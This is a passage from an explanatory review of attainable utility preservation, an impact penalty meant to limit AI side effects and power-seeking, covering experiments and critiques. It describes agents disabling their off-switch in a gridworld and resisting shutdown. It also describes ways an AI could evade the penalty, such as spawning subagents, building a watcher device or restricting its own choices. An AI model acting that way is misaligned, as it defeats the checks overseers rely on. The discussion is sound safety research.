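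Relative reachability penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. It fails two levels because of its inaction baseline and because it counts only decreases. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used stepwise inaction and also penalized increases, as AUP does. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post on the DeepMind Safety Research blog, likewise treats the baseline and the measure of change as separate choices. The table is therefore good evidence for stepwise inaction and for penalizing both directions of change, but it gives little reason to prefer attainable utility to reachability.

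A better reason is that attainable utility may take less computation. Relative reachability needs an estimate for every pair of states, while five random auxiliary goals were enough for AUP in Options. But Options has very few states, and it was not obvious that random goals would work in a larger world.

### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a harder test. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. An agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells. Its reward depends on some colors of cell but not on the fragile green patterns, which the agent can easily wreck on its way. SafeLife has billions of states, and a disturbance in one place can spread.

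In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) could not give each of these states its own random reward, because an agent would never learn to predict the results. Instead, they had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each game screen into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how its actions affected its ability to increase that number, and the last 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty. The post describes an earlier set-up, which compressed the screen into 16 numbers and combined them with random weights.

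The main comparison was with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained without a penalty. The side-effect score measures how much the final arrangement of green cells differs from what it would have been without the agent. In three of the four tasks the agent builds gray patterns on marked tiles, and in the fourth it removes red cells.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
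|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, with random sources of new yellow cells | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% |

The researchers also tried a naive penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. It did as well as AUP on side effects in the easy building task and better in two others, but it consistently earned less reward. With random sources of new cells, the naive agent usually wandered and earned nothing. Replacing the trained compression with a random projection of the screen worked well in that task and had little effect in the others.

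Some of the results are hard to explain. Adding auxiliary goals reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife, four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one. Compressing the screen into more numbers also tended to make things worse, perhaps because the resulting goals were harder to learn. AUP sometimes earned more reward than PPO. The authors suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning, though there is no obvious reason a penalty for side effects would do that. When λ was set too high, the agent stopped moving.

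The exact percentages also deserve some caution, because in a separate set of runs on the easy building task, AUP's default settings produced just over half as many side effects as PPO, not 28%. The paper's appendix suggests that results depend a good deal on which levels the computer generates. The main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on. In other runs, which used a new level for every episode, one version of AUP still had fewer side effects without losing reward.

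Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, were mostly impressed. One called the paper a proof of concept rather than a thorough evaluation of AUP and its competitors. Another pointed out that realistic settings may have no clear equivalent of doing nothing and may make a long period of random exploration impractical. A third noted that several of the main results overlapped considerably.

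These are early results, from small networks that learned a single game from scratch. Turner was still optimistic, and gave 65% credence to some version of AUP solving side-effect problems for subhuman agents across an extremely wide class of real tasks. In June 2021 he added a caveat to *Attainable Utility Preservation*. When an agent physically handles nearby objects, damaging them changes its own abilities and so raises the penalty. An effect on the other side of the world may not change the agent's abilities, so the penalty may miss it. The penalty ignores unreachable stars for the same reason, but other things far from the agent may be close to people. This is a serious limitation for software whose actions mostly affect people and machines elsewhere.

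### Setting the strength of the penalty

Even a good penalty needs the right strength. If it is too weak, a catastrophic plan may still be optimal, and if it is too strong, the agent does nothing. Turner gives each plan a utility and an impact, and supposes that the agent maximizes utility − impact/R. Here R is the exchange rate between utility and impact. It works like 1/λ, so a low R makes the agent cautious.

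He illustrates the trade-off with odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 and takes one hour, while a newspaper route pays $45 and takes four. For someone who values an hour at $10, the lawn is worth a net $10 and the route only $5. The route is worth less even though it pays an average of $11.25 an hour, because its three extra hours add only $25 to what the lawn pays, or about $8.33 an hour.

As R rises, the agent moves to a higher-impact plan only when the extra utility justifies the extra impact. Designers can start with a very low R and raise it until the agent does something useful. But the next increase might make a catastrophic plan optimal, so Turner looked for conditions that guarantee a gap between the R at which the agent becomes useful and the R at which a catastrophic plan becomes optimal.

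Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, the largest impact of any reasonable plan is 1, and every catastrophe has at least 10 times that impact. Suppose also that the best reasonable plan has at least 0.3 more utility than the worst plan the designers would accept. Some acceptable plan will then be optimal by the time R reaches 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A catastrophe has a utility of at most 1, so it cannot beat doing nothing until R reaches 10. After getting an acceptable plan, the designers could therefore triple R before they had to worry about a catastrophe. Turner calls this a buffer of 2, because the gap between the two thresholds is twice the first threshold.

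The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on the factor of 10, which has to come from the impact measure. Turner admits that designers would have to estimate this factor informally. They would also need a safe starting value for R, for which he suggests the impact of making one paperclip. One reader preferred a hard limit on impact, because a plan with enormous impact could have even greater utility. Turner answered, correctly, that the bound on utility rules this out, but the designers then have to make sure that the agent's utility is bounded.

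### Later uses

Later researchers have borrowed parts of AUP. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline but penalizes only negative effects. The reasoning behind Correction implies that such a penalty would not discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), Nayebi makes AUP one of five components of an agent designed to accept correction. In order of priority, the agent defers to humans, keeps its off-switch working, tells the truth, limits its impact and does its task. Since the agent cannot observe the whole world, the impact penalty uses its beliefs. It compares the value the agent expects each auxiliary function to have after acting with the value it would expect after doing nothing for one step. One suggested function is the chance that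 something in the environment will switch the agent off. The comparison covers only the next state, so it measures attainability only if the designer builds a forecast into the function, as the switch-off example does.

The proof depends on how heavily each component is weighted. If the set of possible penalties is finite, there is a smallest one above zero. If task utility lies between −B and B, it can vary by at most 2B. Nayebi weights impact heavily enough that even the smallest nonzero penalty outweighs a difference of 2B. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* then shows that a policy that sometimes causes avoidable impact always scores worse than an otherwise identical policy that doesn't. The work is purely theoretical, and Nayebi says it is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

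Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tested an AUP-style penalty on language-model agents. They replaced attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller language models. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action. The method adjusts λ to keep the long-run rate of violations near a chosen target. With a target of 15% and the settings in their game experiment, a full violation raises λ by 0.085 and each step without a violation lowers it by 0.015.

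In that experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure full of moral choices while five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options on matters such as harm and honesty. With the 15% target, the violation rate was 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without the penalty, and the reward was about the same. A 5% target cut the rate to 6.2% but also reduced the reward by about a quarter. Separate calls to Sonnet counted the violations and therefore also determined which action was the cautious default, so the figures depend on that model's judgment. In a coding test, weaker models also kept a stronger agent's rate of sabotage close to the chosen targets, though the agent solved fewer problems.

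These results support the form of Turner's penalty more than the theory behind it. The overseers were looking for ethical problems, whereas a random auxiliary goal contains no information about ethics. The method also learns how cautious to be from past violations. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this makes it less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, the events Turner most wanted an impact measure to prevent.

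## The version for superhuman agents and the objections to it

The agents in the gridworlds and SafeLife were too weak to search for loopholes in their penalty. Turner expected a superhuman agent to find some, so he redesigned the penalty for an agent that can work out the best plan instantly.

Turner started with a single auxiliary goal, survival, which gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. Most kinds of power help an agent stay on, so this penalty discourages it from hoarding resources, dodging shutdown or taking over the world. Designers could also compare acting and then waiting a week with just waiting a week. He thought this version correctly penalized the agent's behavior in all the classic stories of AI catastrophe, without using any information about human values.

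But an agent usually wants power to achieve its own goal, and its ability to survive is only a proxy for that power. A very capable agent might find a plan that makes it far better at achieving its own goal while its measured ability to survive stays the same. In Turner's example, the agent builds a machine that watches its behavior. If the agent ever starts pursuing survival as a goal, the machine limits it to its original chance of surviving. The agent can then gain as much power as it likes without being penalized. Random auxiliary goals have the same weakness, because a similar device could hold the agent's ability to achieve them constant.

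### Four revisions

Turner's first revision was to drop the auxiliary goals and use the agent's own reward function, R. With Q now measuring the agent's ability to achieve R, the penalty becomes

λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)| / Q(s, ∅).

Agent-reward AUP penalizes the agent for becoming better able to achieve R. If the agent wants power only to do better at R, this penalty should remove the motive. The agent also can't improve its ability to achieve R without raising the measurement, because that ability is what is measured.

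The agent is maximizing R minus a penalty, so one might worry that its ability to gain this penalized reward could rise sharply without being noticed. Turner replied that the penalty only subtracts, so the agent can never attain more penalized reward than it could attain of R. Limiting how much R it can attain therefore also limits how much penalized reward it can attain. He noted that the attainable penalized reward could still rise as far as the attainable R, but didn't think this was a big deal. It may matter more than he thought, because a superhuman agent's attainable R could be enormous from the start.

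The second revision removes immediate reward from the penalty. Q(s, a) includes the reward the agent gets right away, so the first formula penalizes the agent for earning any reward at all. Turner replaced Q in the numerator with F(a), the expected value of V* in the next state after action a, so the numerator becomes |F(a) − F(∅)|. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that this is safe only if the agent can safely grab as much R as possible one step at a time, since the penalty no longer covers immediate reward.

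The third revision changes the denominator that scales the penalty. Turner thought an agent could probably raise its attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but that going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably mean taking power from people. The second gain is more dangerous but gets a smaller penalty, and the old denominator, Q(s, ∅), shrinks the penalty further as the agent becomes more powerful. Turner replaced it with V*(s) − Q(s, ∅), which is how much the agent loses by doing nothing for one step. If the loss is zero, the agent does nothing.

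Suppose the best action leads to a future worth 100, waiting leads to one worth 99.9, neither brings any immediate reward, and γ is 0.99. With the old denominator, the penalty for the best action is λ × 0.1/98.9, or about 0.001λ. With the new one, it is λ × 0.1/0.099, or about 1.01λ.

The fourth revision penalizes only increases. An agent that pursues R already has a reason to avoid becoming worse at it. Cautious plans also often lower the agent's prospects, because they pass up the best way of achieving R, and Turner did not want to discourage them. The final formula is

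R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × max(F(a) − F(∅), 0) / (V*(s) − Q(s, ∅)).

Designers would still need a buffer between reasonable and catastrophic plans, so the formula would have to penalize the catastrophic ones perhaps ten times as heavily.

Turner tested the final formula in one environment, the Correction gridworld, where the agent can finish its task only by disabling its off-switch. The agent disabled the switch whenever λ was at most 1 with the original one-step penalty, but only when λ was at most 0.125 with the revised penalty.

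This is an improvement, but it is hard to interpret. The two formulas multiply λ by quantities on different scales, so the thresholds are not directly comparable. An agent too cautious to do anything would also pass.

### Can an agent pursue a goal without getting better at it?

Turner summed up the idea as optimizing an objective without becoming more able to optimize it. Rohin Shah said he didn't know what that meant. Optimizing for something means acting over time to produce as much of it as possible, and becoming more able to optimize for it means acting now so that later actions can produce more of it. Only actions that pay off immediately do the first without the second. The closest Shah could come to an interpretation was therefore an agent that takes whatever reward is nearest, which would be too short-sighted to be useful.

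The final formula bears this out. Suppose the best action, a*, brings the same immediate reward, r, as doing nothing. Then

V*(s) − Q(s, ∅) = [r + γF(a*)] − [r + γF(∅)] = γ[F(a*) − F(∅)].

The penalty for a* is λ[F(a*) − F(∅)] divided by this quantity. The size of the gain cancels out, leaving λ/γ. In the example above, the penalty for the best action would still be 1.01λ if waiting led to a future worth 50 instead of 99.9.

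The formula therefore penalizes harmless progress too. Suppose an agent is in an empty corridor, ten steps from a single reward of 1, with γ at 0.996. Each of the first nine steps receives a penalty slightly larger than λ. The last step receives none, because it brings the reward and leaves nothing further to gain. The agent will set out only if λ is below about 0.11, although walking down a corridor gives it no power over anyone. Turner also attributed the penalty in Correction to the optimal steps the agent takes before it reaches the goal.

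Turner answered Shah with the example of a factory. The owner can tell a manager to make a lot of paperclips this month, but threaten to fire the manager for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Turner also distinguished between just making ten paperclips a day and taking over the planet, acquiring a conglomerate that could make millions, and still making only ten a day. The output is the same, but only the second plan involves a huge gain in ability.

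Shah thought the instruction made sense only because the owner had named particular things that the manager already understood. Even then, he was unsure whether the instruction allowed the manager to repair a broken machine, buy a new factory, make people work longer hours or switch to a steel that caused fewer defects. He also asked what it would mean to optimize for curing cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner called these good questions but did not answer them. He said he still felt there was something to the idea.

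The factory example shows that people can distinguish some gains in capacity from ordinary work. But it doesn't support the formula, which treats the agent's best option the same way whether it is the best next step toward ten paperclips or toward world domination.

Shah also objected more generally to measuring an optimal agent's power by its own goal. V* already assumes that the agent will follow its best plan. If that plan is to take over the world, and the world is deterministic, the agent's attainable utility includes the takeover before it happens. The formula registers a change only because it compares acting now with waiting a step, so it mostly measures how much the agent would lose by delaying. Auxiliary goals avoid this problem because the best plan for R is not the best plan for them, so following it can change the agent's ability to achieve them. Shah thought auxiliary goals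 were a good proxy for power, though one that a clever agent could game, and that Turner had given up most of this benefit.

Turner replied that he meant power in the intuitive sense, as opportunities that a roughly human-level intelligence could notice and exploit. In that sense, a superhuman agent that acquires a fortune has gained power even if it always knew it would. Shah countered that "be nice" or "do what I mean" would also solve the problem if designers could reward an agent for following the intuitive meaning. Turner eventually said that he was defending only the concept, and that its correctness should make people only slightly more optimistic about formulas for superintelligent agents.

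Another reader noticed a problem with the new denominator. Because the penalty depends on how an action compares with the best one available, an agent could reduce the penalty for a power grab by arranging to have an even better option at the same time. If the best action would improve its prospects by 1,000 and seizing control of a country would improve them by 100, the penalty for seizing control is only about a tenth of λ. The reader imagined an agent that sacrifices its chance to colonize distant galaxies to gain total control of the Milky Way. Turner hoped that bounding the reward and leaving a large enough buffer would prevent this. He admitted that the denominator, unlike the other revisions, did not follow directly from the idea behind AUP.

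### Krakovna's objections and Turner's concessions

Victoria Krakovna was "puzzled and disappointed" that the sequence ended with agent-reward AUP. She argued that random goals have a decent chance of covering the outcomes people care about, but that the agent's own reward is usually a poor guide to those outcomes, which is why an impact measure is needed in the first place.

Turner replied that AUP is meant to protect people by limiting the agent's power, not by preserving human values directly. Shah pointed out that penalizing an AI for getting better at its own goal protects people's ability to pursue theirs only if the penalty keeps the AI's power low. He did not believe it would unless the penalty was strong enough to make the agent do nothing.

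Krakovna also suspected that the agent would either do nothing or maximize its reward, depending on λ, because the formula sets the reward and the penalty against each other. A rough calculation supports this. Let D be V*(s) − Q(s, ∅), the most the agent can gain over waiting. An action with the same immediate reward as waiting that achieves a fraction f of this gain is worth fD more than waiting and incurs a penalty of fλ/γ, for a net benefit of f(D − λ/γ). If D is greater than λ/γ, the agent does best by choosing the action with f equal to 1, as it would without a penalty. If D is smaller, it does best by waiting. The calculation ignores penalties at later steps, so it is not a proof, but it never favors the moderate plans Turner was hoping for.

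Agent-reward AUP also ignores any damaging side effect that doesn't help the agent, whereas designers can set up AUP with random goals to penalize damage. In Krakovna's virus laboratory, the AI would be penalized for reading biology textbooks but not for letting the virus escape. Turner agreed that the method would do badly in SafeLife and called it "wildly inappropriate" for such problems. He had designed it for a superintelligent agent, which he thought would avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it, because it would know that breaking them would get it into trouble. On this view, power-seeking has to be dealt with first. That order is reasonable, but it doesn't protect people from an AI that can cause a disaster nobody can punish it for.

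Krakovna also considered one gridworld far too little evidence. She proposed an environment in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. A successful agent would choose the first option instead of jumping between the other two as λ changed. Turner had already objected to her claim that nobody had validated the method, though he accepted that nobody had validated it *thoroughly*. He was interested in further tests and conceded that his equations did not work as well as he would like.

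In the closing post, Turner gave 65% credence to the claim that, for superhuman agents, penalizing increases in the agent's own attainable utility is better than penalizing increases in other attainable utilities. He gave 25% credence to the claim that some simple formula avoids catastrophe. He later changed his mind about the first claim. A reader had asked how a paperclip-making agent could get anything done if its first step was only to move its arm toward some wire. Turner replied that an agent can accept a step without reward for the sake of later reward, but he agreed that the own-utility formula penalizes the agent for moving toward its objective, which he called "weird". He said that over the previous year he had come to think that penalizing average gains across many goals leads to more sensible incentives.

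### Power outside the agent

Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written the 2017 proposal to measure impact by changes in a huge number of variables, found a problem that affects both versions of AUP. The penalty counts only what the agent itself could achieve. If the agent creates another system, called a subagent, and gives up enough control over it, the subagent's abilities do not count as the agent's own. The subagent can then become powerful in pursuit of R while the agent's measured ability stays the same. AUP's stepwise baseline makes the problem worse because it compares each action with doing nothing, so an agent that does nothing after creating the subagent incurs no further penalty.

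In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong argued that the subagent is a vivid example of a more general problem. An agent can evade a penalty based on what it *could* do in the future by restricting its own future choices. A rule against having the power to do something then becomes a much weaker rule against actually doing it. The restriction could be physical or part of the agent's programming, and it need not involve a second agent.

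Armstrong's result depends on the direction of the penalty, because subagents defeat a penalty for gaining abilities but not one for losing them. Relative reachability penalizes losses, so it holds up better than AUP, at least with an ordinary inaction baseline. The original AUP penalizes both gains and losses, and a subagent defeats only the penalty on gains. Turner's fourth revision removed the penalty on losses, leaving only the one that a subagent defeats. Measures that count changes in the world itself, which Turner rejected at the start of the sequence, also hold up better, because they count a change no matter who makes it.

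Turner had hoped that using the agent's own reward would rule out such tricks. He now basically agreed with Armstrong's general point, and wondered whether some design would give the agent no incentive to restrict itself. But he said critics had often declared AUP doomed because of problems that better design choices then fixed, so he would be surprised if this one could not be solved. Armstrong replied that people had often declared that an impact measure would work, only for him to find a way to break it. Both were half joking, but Armstrong's record is more relevant when an agent could do great harm through a single remaining loophole. Turner later thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem had no clean solution, though he said he had not yet thought hard about it.

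### Would a working measure help?

Some critics doubted that an impact measure would be much use even if it worked. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recommended a grant for Turner's research but wrote that work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of alignment. He supported the grant because he liked how Turner did research and people whose judgment he trusted were excited about the work. Without their endorsement, he would have worried about drawing attention away from more promising approaches.

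Turner quoted this comment when he asked LessWrong readers for the *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. A user, Vaniver, replied that breaking a problem into parts helps only if the parts can be solved separately. Vaniver expected impact measures to be part of *implementing* a solution to alignment, but didn't think that solving them alone would bring anyone much closer to a solution.

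The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that limiting an AI's impact would address the most likely kind of failure. He expected AI to make the world faster-changing and more complicated, until people needed AI to understand or steer events. They might lose control over months or years, without any AI having a much larger impact than its designers intended. In such a world people would want AI to help them negotiate agreements and improve institutions, and it is unclear what "low impact" would mean for those tasks. Christiano thought low impact would be useful if everyone had the technology to transform the world and had agreed not to use it, but he considered that situation quite unlikely.

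Competition is another difficulty, because developers under pressure tend to cut corners on safety, especially when it slows training or makes the product less useful. Turner noted that if many groups could build powerful AI but none could align it, the first group to weaken the penalty too far or remove it could cause a catastrophe. Other groups' AUP agents would probably lack the power to stop it.

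Turner agreed with much of this and said that he was "not that excited" about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. He valued the research mainly as deconfusion. He took the term from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who used it to mean learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Turner thought work on AUP had clarified what impact and power are and when optimal agents seek power. These benefits don't depend on the final formula. Shah rejected the formula but still thought that building AI systems that don't seek power was a reasonable plan and might be an important part of alignment.

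Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI alignment, listed some more practical uses. A penalty could restrain an AI that was still learning what people value and relax as the AI gathered evidence, or it could limit an AI built for one narrow task. It could also apply only during training and testing, when developers know least about what a system will do. This partly avoids the problem of competition, because the finished product would not need the penalty. Developers would still need a way to build the penalty into whatever goals the system developed during training, and Barnett found it difficult to imagine exactly how they would do that.
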